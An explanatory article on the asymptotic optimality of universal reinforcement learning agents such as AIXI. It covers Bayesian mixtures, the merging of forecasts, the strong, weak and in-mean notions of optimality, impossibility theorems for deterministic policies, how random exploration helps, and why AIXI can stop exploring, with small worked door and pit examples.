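# Asymptotic optimality of universal reinforcement learning agents, model-based and model-free

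## Agents, environments and the Bayesian mixture

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent takes actions, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in an initially unknown environment. Most of the theory assumes a simple environment, such as a board game with a fixed list of positions. General reinforcement learning drops nearly all of those assumptions and allows, for instance, any process that a computer program can generate. A universal agent is a mathematical agent meant to learn in such a large class of environments, and it is usually defined without regard to how much computation it needs.

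The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, claimed to have strong arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. Later researchers found environments in which AIXI never comes to act optimally, and they designed other agents that provably become optimal over time, in various senses. Every agent with such a proof learned a model of its environment until Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved a similar result for AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards instead. The notation below mostly follows theirs. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, treats the same setting at greater length.

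### The setting

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ from a finite set and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π assigns to every history a probability distribution over the next action. An environment ν assigns to every history and action a probability distribution over the next percept. We write μ for the true environment, which the agent does not know.

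This section uses one small example throughout. The agent has two actions, wait and open. Waiting gives a reward of 0.5. Opening the door for the first time gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent permanently to another room, where every later step gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. We call this environment the good door. The bad door is the same except that every step in the other room gives a reward of 0. The agent observes only its reward.

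Rewards now count for more than rewards later. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t is

Rₜ = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ keeps the return between 0 and 1, like the rewards. The value V(π, ν, h) is the expected return of policy π in environment ν from history h. The action-value Q(π, ν, h, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. (The papers write π as a superscript and ν as a subscript.) The Bellman equations express each quantity through the other:

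V(π, ν, h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a)

Q(π, ν, h, a) = Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · ((1 − γ)r + γV(π, ν, hae))

Here r is the reward contained in the percept e, and hae is the history h followed by action a and percept e. The value of an action is 1 − γ times the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the resulting history.

With γ = 0.9 and the good door, always waiting has value 0.5, while opening has action-value 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The optimal value V∗(ν, h), the highest that any policy can reach, is therefore 0.9 before the door opens. An agent that waits once and then opens gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86, so waiting one step lowers the value by 0.04. In general, replacing the average over actions in the first equation with the maximum gives the optimal value.

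Discounting also limits how far ahead an agent needs to look. Rewards from H steps ahead onwards can together change the return by at most (1 − γ)(γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …), which equals γᴴ. The effective horizon for a tolerance η is the smallest H for which γᴴ ≤ η. For γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01 it is 44 steps, since 0.9⁴³ is about 0.0108 and 0.9⁴⁴ about 0.0097. For γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance, it is 459 steps.

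Under this geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. If the reward at step t instead has weight proportional to 1/t², the horizon for a tolerance of 0.01 is about 99t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Some results in later sections depend on the discounting scheme.

### Why the setting is harder than a Markov decision process

Most proofs in reinforcement learning concern Markov decision processes, environments in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action. The latest observation then serves as the state, and an agent can learn what an action does in a state by returning to that state many times. Leike cites a guarantee that, in a process with S states and A actions, a known algorithm loses roughly d·S·√(A·t) in total reward over t steps compared with the best policy. Here d measures how many steps it takes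 on average to get from one state to any other.

In general reinforcement learning, S and d can both be infinite. Only the whole history is sure to contain everything relevant, and no history recurs, because each is longer than the one before. The agent therefore has to apply what it learned after one history to a different one, and it can do this only through its hypotheses about the environment.

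Mistakes may also be permanent. No sequence of actions brings back the 0.5 once the agent is behind the bad door. Theorems about Markov decision processes commonly exclude such traps by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent also observes only part of the environment, so two situations can look the same but call for different actions. For example, a card player who sees only the table has to remember which cards have already been played.

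The framework still assumes that actions and percepts come from finite sets, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Leike points out that this last assumption fits a chess program well but a robot less well, because a robot is part of the world it acts in.

### The mixture environment and AIXI

An agent that knew μ could solve the Bellman equations and act. An agent that does not know μ can put a weighted average of candidates in its place. Let M be a countable class of environments, and let w be a prior that gives each environment in M a positive weight, with weights that sum to 1. Write ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for the probability that ν gives to a sequence of percepts when the agent takes the listed actions. It is the product of the one-step probabilities. The mixture environment ξ is then

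ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), with the sum over all ν in M.

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which ξ does not predict. The mixture is itself an environment, and its one-step forecasts are weighted averages of the candidates' forecasts, with the weights updated by Bayes' rule. After history h, the weight of ν is w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). An environment gains weight if it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did.

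AIXI is the optimal policy in ξ when M contains all computable environments and each has a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the inclusion of all these environments to Epicurus, who would keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and the weighting to Ockham, who would prefer the simplest. The formal definition uses a slightly larger class that also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Kim and Lee use the name AIXI more broadly, for the optimal policy in the mixture over any countable class.

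AIXI chooses an action by solving the Bellman equations for optimal values with ξ in place of μ. At every future step, it takes the best action and averages over the percepts that might follow. With two actions and two possible percepts, a plan 44 steps deep has 4⁴⁴ branches, about 3 × 10²⁶. The definition does not limit computation or require ξ to be computable, and no program computes ξ exactly for this class.

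We can apply the same calculation to the door example, which has a class of two environments. Suppose each has prior weight ½. Opening leads to an expected reward of ½ at every later step, so its value in the mixture is 0.9 × ½ = 0.45, while always waiting has value 0.5. Opening later gives a weighted average of these two values, which cannot exceed 0.5. The optimal policy in this mixture therefore always waits. It would open only if the good door had a weight above 5/9.

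### Merging, and the actions it leaves out

The proofs in this field mostly assume that the true environment belongs to M. Leike considers the assumption weak when M holds every computable environment, because current physical theories are computable. (It becomes harder to meet when the agent has to predict other agents like itself, or its own behaviour, and there it goes by the name of the grain-of-truth condition.) Given the assumption, one inequality follows at once. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

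ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

for every sequence of percepts and actions. The constant w(μ) does not shrink with time. If the true environment has prior weight 1/1000, the mixture gives the percepts that occur at least a thousandth of their true probability, after ten steps and after ten million. Measured as code length, forecasting with ξ instead of μ wastes at most ten bits over the agent's entire life.

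Fix a policy π. Let P be the probability distribution over infinite histories that π generates in μ, and let F, for forecast, be the one that π generates in ξ. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by the probabilities that π gives to its own actions gives F(h) ≥ w(μ) · P(h) for every history h. Any event with probability zero under F therefore also has probability zero under P, which means that P is absolutely continuous with respect to F.

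The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event. Write D(h) for the distance between what P and F predict about the future after history h, where events may concern the whole infinite future as well as the next percept. Blackwell and Dubins (1962), in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, proved that absolute continuity implies merging, which means that D(h) tends to zero with P-probability one as the history grows.

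A lecture by the economics teaching project QuantEcon, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, gives a proof that becomes shorter in the present case. Let Z(h) = P(h)/F(h). By the inequality above, Z never exceeds 1/w(μ). Under F its expected next value always equals its present value, and a bounded process with that property settles down to a limit Z∞ with probability one. The distance has an exact formula:

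D(h) = E(|Z∞ − Z(h)| given h) / 2Z(h), with the expectation under F.

The numerator goes to zero because Z converges. The denominator stays away from zero with P-probability 1, because P(Z∞ = 0) = 0. The product w(μ) · Z(h) is the posterior weight of the true environment, and it tends to a positive limit, which need not be 1.

This argument depends on the prior giving positive weight to the truth. QuantEcon simulated two observers of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One began with an expected rate of 11 per cent and the other with 89 per cent, and the distance between their forecasts fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 flips. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover that run, because each observer spread belief continuously over all possible rates and so gave zero weight to exactly 65 per cent. A different theorem accounts for the convergence. A countable class with positive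 weights avoids the problem. The simulation also suggests how slowly forecasts can merge even for a coin, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not specify a speed.

Because returns lie between 0 and 1, the value of a policy π computed in the mixture ξ differs from its true value by at most D(h). Leike concludes that a Bayesian agent learns the value of whatever policy it follows, in every environment of the class.

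The conclusion holds only for the policy the agent follows. In the earlier example, the agent waits forever with equal weights on the two doors. Both candidates forecast a reward of 0.5 at every step, so the mixture's forecast is perfect and D is zero throughout. The weights stay at ½ because waiting produces no percept that distinguishes the doors. The mixture's estimate for opening therefore stays at 0.45, while the true value is 0.9 or 0. An error about an action with probability zero adds nothing to the distance between P and F, so AIXI can forecast its own future correctly and still fail to become optimal.

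Merging guarantees on-policy learning, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. Off-policy learning estimates the value of a different policy, usually the optimal one, from data the agent collects while following its current policy.

A model-based agent learns to predict percepts and uses those predictions to choose its actions, as AIXI does with ξ. A model-free agent learns values or policies directly, without learning to predict percepts. Kim and Lee describe the model-free approach as dominant in practical reinforcement learning.

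The two distinctions are independent. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for Markov decision processes, is model-free and off-policy, while SARSA is model-free and on-policy. Merging also does not require a model of the environment, because the theorem applies to any sequence of data whose true source has positive weight in the predictor's prior. Kim and Lee apply it to sequences that contain the agent's own returns.

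## What asymptotic optimality means, and where it is impossible

An agent that always waits in front of the good door has a value of 0.5, while opening the door is worth 0.9. The difference of 0.4 is its optimality gap. In general, the optimality gap of a policy π in the true environment μ after a history h is

V∗(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

Both values start from h, the history that π itself has produced in μ. The gap lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 0 when π acts optimally from h onwards. We write g(t) for the gap just before step t, which may be random because actions and percepts may be random.

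An agent that does not know μ needs time to learn about it. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of universal agents, points out that the time needed depends on the environment. No single deadline would work for all environments, so the definitions concern the limit and do not specify a speed. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, consider concrete convergence rates likely impossible for environment classes this large.

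Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that the limit is meaningful only because the return is renormalised at every step. If the weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on instead ran from the agent's first step without restarting, all the rewards after step 100 would together weigh less than 0.00003, and every agent's gap would shrink to zero however badly it played.

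### The notions and their relations

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined strong and weak versions of asymptotic optimality. Later papers added optimality in mean and a version with a tolerance ε. A policy has one of these properties in a class M if the corresponding condition below holds in every environment μ of M, on the histories that the policy itself produces there. The last two columns apply each condition to a sequence of gaps, regardless of which agent would produce it.

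| Notion | Condition | Gap of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise 0 | Gap of 0.05 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | g(t) → 0 with probability one | fails | fails |
| In mean | E[g(t)] → 0 | fails | fails |
| Weak | (g(1) + … + g(t))/t → 0 with probability one | holds | fails |
| Strong with tolerance ε = 0.1 | lim sup g(t) ≤ 0.1 with probability one | fails | holds |

The limit superior (lim sup) of the gap is the highest level that the gap keeps returning to, or coming arbitrarily close to, no matter how much time passes. Kim and Lee use it to define strong asymptotic ε-optimality, the property in the last row.

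The two sequences show that neither weak optimality nor strong ε-optimality implies the other. In the sequence with rare gaps, 11 of the first 1,024 steps have a gap of 1, so the average gap is about 0.011, and it keeps falling. But gaps of 1 keep recurring, so the sequence never stays within any tolerance below 1. The constant sequence always stays within the tolerance of 0.1, but its average gap remains 0.05. A weakly optimal agent may therefore keep making arbitrarily bad mistakes, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time, while a strongly ε-optimal agent eventually makes no mistake worse than ε but may never stop making small ones.

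Strong optimality implies all the others in the table. If the gap tends to zero, so does its time-average, and because the gap never exceeds 1, its expectation also tends to zero. Conversely, a single policy that is strongly ε-optimal for every positive ε is strongly optimal. Having a different policy for each ε is not enough, because the gap may not tend to zero for any of them.

Optimality in mean is equivalent to optimality in probability, which means that for every η > 0, the probability that g(t) exceeds η tends to zero. For example, if the expected gap is 0.001, the probability of a gap above 0.1 is at most 0.01. Conversely, the expected gap is at most η plus the probability that the gap exceeds η.

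Optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality. Let block n run from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and let the gap be 1 throughout the block with probability 1/n, independently of the other blocks, and 0 otherwise. The expected gap in block n is 1/n, which tends to zero. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, so with probability one the gap is 1 throughout infinitely many blocks. Each of these blocks makes up more than half of all steps up to its end, so the time-average rises above ½ every time. Weak optimality does not imply optimality in mean either. The gaps in the rare-gap sequence are not random, so the expected gap is 1 whenever one occurs.

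Leike considers the weak notion and optimality in mean less different than they look, since both allow infinitely many bad mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a mistake to vanish, while the weak notion requires the share of time spent on mistakes to vanish. Lattimore and Hutter admit that the average in their weak notion is somewhat arbitrary. One could instead require, for example, that the number of serious errors grow more slowly than the logarithm of time. They chose the weakest version that they thought still made sense, but no agent can satisfy even that version under some discount functions.

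A self-optimizing policy also does well on histories that it did not produce. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, introduced the term for a policy whose value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. Leike attributes much of the later confusion to a theorem about this property that did not state clearly which policy generates the histories. Lattimore and Hutter read the property as requiring the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value to vanish on every infinite history, which makes it much stronger than strong optimality. Kim and Lee describe it roughly as off-policy asymptotic optimality.

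The class that contains only the good door and the bad door has a strongly optimal policy but no self-optimizing one. On the history in which some other policy has waited forever, a self-optimizing policy would have to open the door with a probability that tends to one, because the door may be good, and to zero, because it may be bad. No policy can do both. The policy that opens the door at the first step is strongly optimal, because nothing the agent does afterwards affects its rewards, so its gap is zero behind either door.

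### Counting from the history reached

That last policy is optimal in the limit even if it has just permanently given up 0.5 per step for 0. The gap compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position, and behind the bad door the best policy also gets nothing. Lattimore and Hutter note that both their notions would count an agent as optimal even if it had deliberately walked into an inescapable "hell". They regard this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning where mistakes can be permanent.

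An alternative is to compare the agent with the best policy from the first step. Regret over m steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for μ minus that of the agent. Leike gives an example with two environments. In one, taking α as the first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and taking β leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that chooses α with probability p has a regret of p·m in the first environment and (1 − p)·m in the second, so its regret is at least m/2 in one of them. No agent can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than m in general environments.

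The two standards come closer where an agent can repair its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that follows any policy at first and then switches to the optimal one ends up with a value that approaches the optimal value as the switch comes later. He proves that in such environments optimality in mean implies vanishing regret per step, provided the discounting is well-behaved and its horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies the horizon condition but makes recoverability hard to meet, because the horizon stays fixed and the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery.

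Where mistakes are permanent, the history-relative standard even favors reckless policies. If a policy is strongly optimal in both door environments, its probability of opening the good door must tend to one on a history of nothing but waiting, because opening that door leads to a better life. The policy therefore opens the good door at some point with probability one. The bad door produces exactly the same percepts until it is opened, so the policy opens that door with probability one too. *AIXIjs* makes the general point that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent becomes asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to fall into them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) develops this into a theorem about agents that destroy themselves by exploring.

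Asymptotic optimality is therefore a measure of learning more than of success. A policy that meets this standard has learned enough to do as well as any policy could from its current position. Large classes of agents cannot meet even this modest standard.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

The three parts of Theorem 8 of Lattimore and Hutter all concern deterministic computable environments, in which a program computes the next percept from the history and the action. The negative results also hold for larger classes that contain this one, such as the class of all computable environments, including random ones. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function that returns a single action, so the theorem covers only deterministic policies, a limit that Leike stresses.

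By Part 1, no policy is strongly optimal in this class if the discount function is computable. In the proof, the agent has two actions, up and down, and observes only its reward. In the flat environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down always gives 0, so the optimal policy always plays up and has value 0.5. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose that some deterministic policy π is strongly optimal.

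If π plays down three times in a row from step t in the flat environment, it earns nothing on those steps and at most 0.5 on each later one. Its value before step t is therefore at most 0.9³ × 0.5 = 0.3645, and its gap is at least 0.1355. Because the gap tends to zero, it can be this large only finitely often, so from some step T on, π never plays down three times in a row.

The unlocking environment is identical to the flat environment before step T. From step T on, up still gives a reward of 0.5, and down still gives 0 until the agent has played it three times in a row, counting from step T. The third of these downs gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down.

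Because π is deterministic, it takes the same actions as in the flat environment as long as it receives the same rewards. Those actions never include three downs in a row after step T, so π never unlocks anything and its rewards stay the same. Its value stays at or below 0.5. An agent that always plays down from any step T or later receives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The gap of π in the unlocking environment is therefore at least 0.31 at every step from T onwards, which contradicts the assumption that π is strongly optimal in the whole class.

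For other discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter make the run of downs just long enough to carry more than a quarter of the discount weight. With a factor of 0.9, the run is three steps long, since two steps carry 0.19 of the weight and three carry 0.271. Their general bound on the gap in the unlocking environment is ¼.

The argument needs the unlocking environment to be computable. A program for it has to contain the number T and count consecutive downs. Nobody needs to know T, as long as a program containing the right value exists. The program does not contain the policy π, so Part 1 also covers deterministic policies that no program can compute, including AIXI. The program does depend on the discount function, because it has to compute how many downs to require. Lattimore and Hutter think it likely that strongly optimal policies exist for some incomputable discount functions, but expect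 those functions to be pathological.

In the flat environment, a strongly optimal policy must stop exploring for three steps in a row, so the environment can later change without the agent detecting it. According to Leike, an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring forever, each time for an entire effective horizon. Shorter exploration would miss rewards that take longer to unlock but still matter to the agent's value. A deterministic agent's policy determines when it will explore, so its value just before exploring already reflects all the reward it will lose, and this loss does not shrink as the agent ages.

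The weak notion allows such losses if they are rare. Suppose an agent plays up except for runs of three downs that begin at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on, and switches to down for good once it has seen a reward of 1. In the flat environment, each down lowers the values at all earlier steps by at most 0.5 in total. The nine runs that begin by step 1,024 therefore add at most 13.5 to the sum of gaps, an average of about 0.013 per step. In an unlocking environment, the agent finds the higher reward during its first run after step T. This deterministic agent is therefore weakly optimal in the flat environment and in every unlocking one.

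Allowing a tolerance helps less, though how much less is not entirely clear. Kim and Lee cite the theorem as showing that no deterministic policy is strongly ε-optimal for any ε below ¼, but the proof just given does not cover that whole range. It produces a large gap in the unlocking environment only if the agent has stopped playing three downs in the flat one. An agent with a tolerance of 0.2 need not stop, because the three downs reduce its value by only 0.1355. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proof covers tolerances below 0.1355, or below about 0.17 if unlocking takes four downs. With Lattimore and Hutter's general numbers, it covers tolerances below ⅛. Larger tolerances would need a different construction.

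### No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal

Part 2 applies to any discount function, and its proof is short. Let π be a deterministic computable policy. After every action, the contrary environment runs a program for π on the preceding history. It gives reward 1 if the agent's action differs from the program's output, and reward 0 otherwise.

The contrary environment is deterministic, and it is computable because π is. At every step, an agent that follows π receives reward 0, while a policy that always chooses a different action from π receives 1. The gap and its time-average are therefore always 1, so π fails the weak notion, as well as the strong notion with any tolerance below 1.

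Lattimore and Hutter do not claim this argument is new, since Shane Legg used it in 2006 against computable predictors. It does not affect AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable and the corresponding contrary environment would lie outside the class. The same holds for the weakly optimal agent that they construct for geometric discounting later in their paper. Any agent that succeeds in this class must be incomputable or randomized.

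How much this matters for real agents depends on how likely they are to meet a contrary environment. Lattimore and Hutter observe that such an environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world does not generally seem adversarial in this way. They are more concerned about the case where the environment is itself a learning agent, because each side might need to become ever more complex to stay ahead of the other.

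Incomputability can also be avoided by having the agent compete in a smaller class than all computable environments. If a program can list every environment in the class, and each of them is computable, then a program with access to random numbers can run Lattimore and Hutter's agent. One example they give is the class of finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. If a policy needs more than a finite memory, its contrary environment is not in this class.

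### A horizon that grows as fast as the agent's age

The agent with runs of three downs succeeded because, under geometric discounting, a test of fixed length is always long enough. Part 3 uses a different discount. Let the reward at step k have weight 1/(k(k + 1)), and let the value at step t be the expected weighted sum of the rewards from t onwards, divided by the sum of their weights. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the weights from step t onwards sum to 1/t, and those from step 2t onwards sum to 1/(2t). Steps t to 2t − 1 therefore carry half of the weight in the value at step t, and all later steps carry the other half. The horizon thus grows in proportion to the agent's age, as it does with weights of 1/t².

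With these weights, no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal. The proof follows the pattern of Part 1. Let the flat environment give reward 0.5 for up and 0.25 for down, and suppose π is weakly optimal.

Suppose first that, in the flat environment, π plays down from step s to step 2s − 1, for infinitely many s. At a step t in this stretch, the remaining downs account for a share of 1 − t/(2s) of the weight. During the first half of the stretch, up to t = 1.5s, this share is at least ¼, so the gap is at least ¼ × 0.25 = 1/16. This half makes up about a quarter of all steps up to the end of the stretch, so the average gap at that point is at least about 1/64. Since this happens for infinitely many s, the average cannot tend to zero, and π is not weakly optimal.

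So, from some step T onwards, π never plays down through a whole stretch from s to 2s − 1. Let the new unlocking environment agree with the flat one, except that down gives a reward of 1 once the agent has completed such a stretch that began at T or later. As before, π never unlocks this reward, so its history is the same in both environments and its value is at most 0.5. Always playing down from a step t ≥ T gives a reward of 0.25 before step 2t and 1 from then on. Each period carries half the weight, so the value is 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625. The gap of π is therefore at least 0.125 at every step from T onwards, and its time-average cannot fall below 0.125 in the limit.

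In the first proof, the tests sacrificed reward but were short, so a weakly optimal agent could space them out until they took up only a small share of its time. Here a useful test at age s lasts s steps, as long as the agent has already run, so no spacing can make that share small. An agent with a growing horizon gives weight to rewards that take proportionally longer to unlock, and it has to test for them.

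Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to extend to other computable discount functions whose horizon grows at least in proportion to age t. Leike reports a theorem from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis that settles this. No deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments if, for some tolerance, the horizon does not grow more slowly than t.

Removing discounting does not avoid the issue. Lattimore and Hutter considered environments in which the total reward over all time never exceeds 1, so that an agent could simply maximise the sum. They found that all their impossibility results remain in this setting and that their positive theorem fails. The choice of discount function therefore determines whether a deterministic agent can be optimal even on average.

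### What random exploration changes

Part 1 relied on π behaving in the unlocking environment exactly as it does in the flat one. A deterministic policy that has stopped exploring in one environment has also stopped in the other. A stochastic policy can keep exploring forever while its probability of exploring tends to zero, which Cohen and colleagues call the key advantage of stochastic policies.

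In the original environments with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose that an agent plays down at step t with probability 1/∛t, independently at each step, and otherwise plays up. If it ever receives a reward of 1, it plays down from then on. In the flat environment, its gap at step t is at most 0.5/∛t, which is 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step one million. The probability of three downs in a row from step t is close to 1/t, and these probabilities sum to infinity. With probability one, the agent therefore plays three downs in a row infinitely often and discovers the higher reward in any unlocking environment. It is strongly optimal in all the environments used in the proof, which no deterministic policy is.

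The exploration probability has to fall slowly enough. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. The agent explores infinitely often, but three independent explorations in a row have probability of about 1/t³, and the sum of these probabilities is finite. The agent would therefore almost surely explore three times in a row only finitely many times.

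The agent must also be free to stop a test partway through. Suppose it tossed one coin and then committed to all three downs. After the first down, two more would be certain, and from that history its value in the flat environment would be at most 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405. A gap of at least 0.095 below the optimal value of 0.5 would recur forever, even though the probability of a gap at any given step tended to zero. This agent would be optimal in mean but not strongly optimal. If the agent instead tosses a new coin at each step, the next down is always unlikely, whatever it has just done. Cohen and colleagues' agent, which they proved strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded, also never commits to finishing an exploration.

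Randomness helps much less against Part 2. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with a random number generator could be weakly optimal, and thought it unlikely. A small change to the contrary environment shows that randomness does not help a policy whose action probabilities are rational numbers computable from the history. Let the environment compute those probabilities and give a reward of 1 for the less likely action, or for up if the two are tied, and 0 for the other. The environment is still deterministic and computable. The agent's expected reward is at most 0.5 per step, while a policy that always takes the less likely action gets 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 at every step. Random exploration thus removes the premise of determinism but does not solve the problem of computability, which fits the fact that the randomised agents with optimality proofs for all computable environments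 are incomputable.

In Part 3, the growing horizon makes random exploration harder but not impossible. An agent can start each block, from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, with a stretch of downs, break it off at each step with probability (ln n)/2ⁿ, and then return to up for the rest of the block. It completes a whole block of downs with probability of about 1/n, so with probability one it does this infinitely often and unlocks whatever there is to unlock. At any moment, however, the expected number of steps left in the stretch is at most 2ⁿ/ln n. This is a share of the block that tends to zero, so the agent's gap in the flat environment also tends to zero. If it switches to down once it has seen a reward of 1, it is strongly optimal in all the environments used in Part 3. The convergence is extremely slow. After about a million steps, when n is 20, the average stretch of downs still takes up nearly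 a third of the block.

Unlike an agent for all computable environments, this agent knows in advance which test to run. Cohen and colleagues needed a bounded horizon to prove strong optimality in that class. Leike and colleagues needed no condition on the discount function, but they proved only optimality in mean for their randomised agent.

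## Why AIXI does not always learn to act optimally

AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected value under its mixture, and merging makes the mixture's forecasts accurate for the actions AIXI actually takes. Hutter proved that such a Bayesian agent becomes optimal in some classes of environments. He conjectured that AIXI would also become optimal, at least on average over time, in the class of all computable environments.

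### When the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing

The Bayes-optimal policy for a class of environments is the optimal policy in the mixture over that class. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all computable environments. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing in any class that has a self-optimizing policy.

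The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with a self-optimizing policy σ. After a history h, each environment ν has a posterior weight w(ν | h), and the value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest such average, so the weighted average of its optimality gaps is no larger than that of σ. A single non-negative term cannot exceed the sum that contains it, which gives

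w(μ | h) · (gap of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · (gap of σ in ν)

Every gap on the right tends to zero because σ is self-optimizing. Their weighted average also tends to zero, since no gap exceeds 1 and finitely many environments carry almost all the weight. On the left, the posterior weight of the true environment tends to a positive limit, so the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy must tend to zero. For example, if the true environment has weight 0.01 and the weighted average gap of σ is 0.0001, then the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy is at most 0.01.

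A bandit problem satisfies the condition. The agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. The reward at step t has weight 1/t², so the horizon grows with the agent's age. A suitable σ ignores the past, pulls each lever a number of times, and then stays with the one that rewarded it more often. If the number of test pulls grows with t, but much more slowly than t, the tests become more reliable while taking up a vanishing share of the horizon. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore becomes optimal in this class, even without an explicit rule for testing the levers.

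Hutter extended this to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. He also considered agents with a known lifetime of m steps and no discounting, and let σ explore for about m^(2/3) steps. With a lifetime of a million steps, σ explores for 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the lifetime, and the estimated probabilities have errors of roughly 0.01.

The argument fails under geometric discounting because the horizon stays the same length, and longer tests would take up all of it. Suppose the agent knows that the first lever gives a reward half the time, and the second lever happens to give none on its first few pulls. The agent may then reasonably settle on the first lever. Pulling it reveals nothing about the second, so the agent may never pull the second lever again, even if it is good.

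The class of all computable environments also fails the condition under any discounting, because it contains both the good-door and bad-door environments, and no policy is self-optimizing for both. Hutter's theorem, though correct, therefore does not apply to AIXI.

The conjecture was still plausible, because asymptotic optimality concerns only the histories that an agent produces itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the conjecture as one about strong asymptotic optimality, but Hutter conjectured only the weak version, and even that is false.

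### How AIXI stops exploring

Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class. He showed that such an agent eventually stops exploring. The following construction uses that idea with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent again has the actions up and down, and AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule.

In the pit environment, playing up gives a reward of 0.5. If the agent plays down at step t, it receives 0 and falls into a pit, where it receives 0 for the next t steps whatever it does. It then climbs out, and the same rules apply again. The best policy always plays up and has value 0.5.

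Let w be the prior weight of the pit environment. This environment is deterministic, so it gives the percepts that occur a probability of 1, while the mixture gives them at most 1. The posterior weight of the pit environment therefore never falls below w. Always playing up has value 0.5 in that environment, and so at least 0.5w in the mixture. Since AIXI maximises value in the mixture, its estimate of its own value is at least 0.5w whenever it is outside the pit.

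Suppose that AIXI fell into the pit infinitely often. Just before a fall at step t, its true value is at most 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ⁺¹, because it is about to receive nothing for t + 1 steps. This bound tends to zero as t grows. Merging makes AIXI's estimate of its own value approach the true value, so the estimates before the falls would also tend to zero. This is impossible because they cannot drop below 0.5w, so AIXI falls only finitely often. Even if w is as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the true value of a fall is below this floor from about step 660 onwards, though the estimate may take longer to approach the true value.

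Let T be a step at which AIXI is outside the pit and after which it never plays down again. The treasure environment is identical to the pit environment before step T. From then on, up still gives 0.5, but the first down gives a reward of 1, and so does every later step. AIXI receives the same percepts and takes the same actions in both environments, so it plays up forever. From T onwards, its value is 0.5 at every step, while playing down is worth 1, so the time-average of the gap tends to 0.5.

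The program for the treasure environment only has to contain the right number T, as in the impossibility theorem for deterministic policies. For other discount functions, the pit must last long enough to cover nearly all of the remaining weight, so the program also has to compute the horizon. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) includes a condition of this kind in its title.

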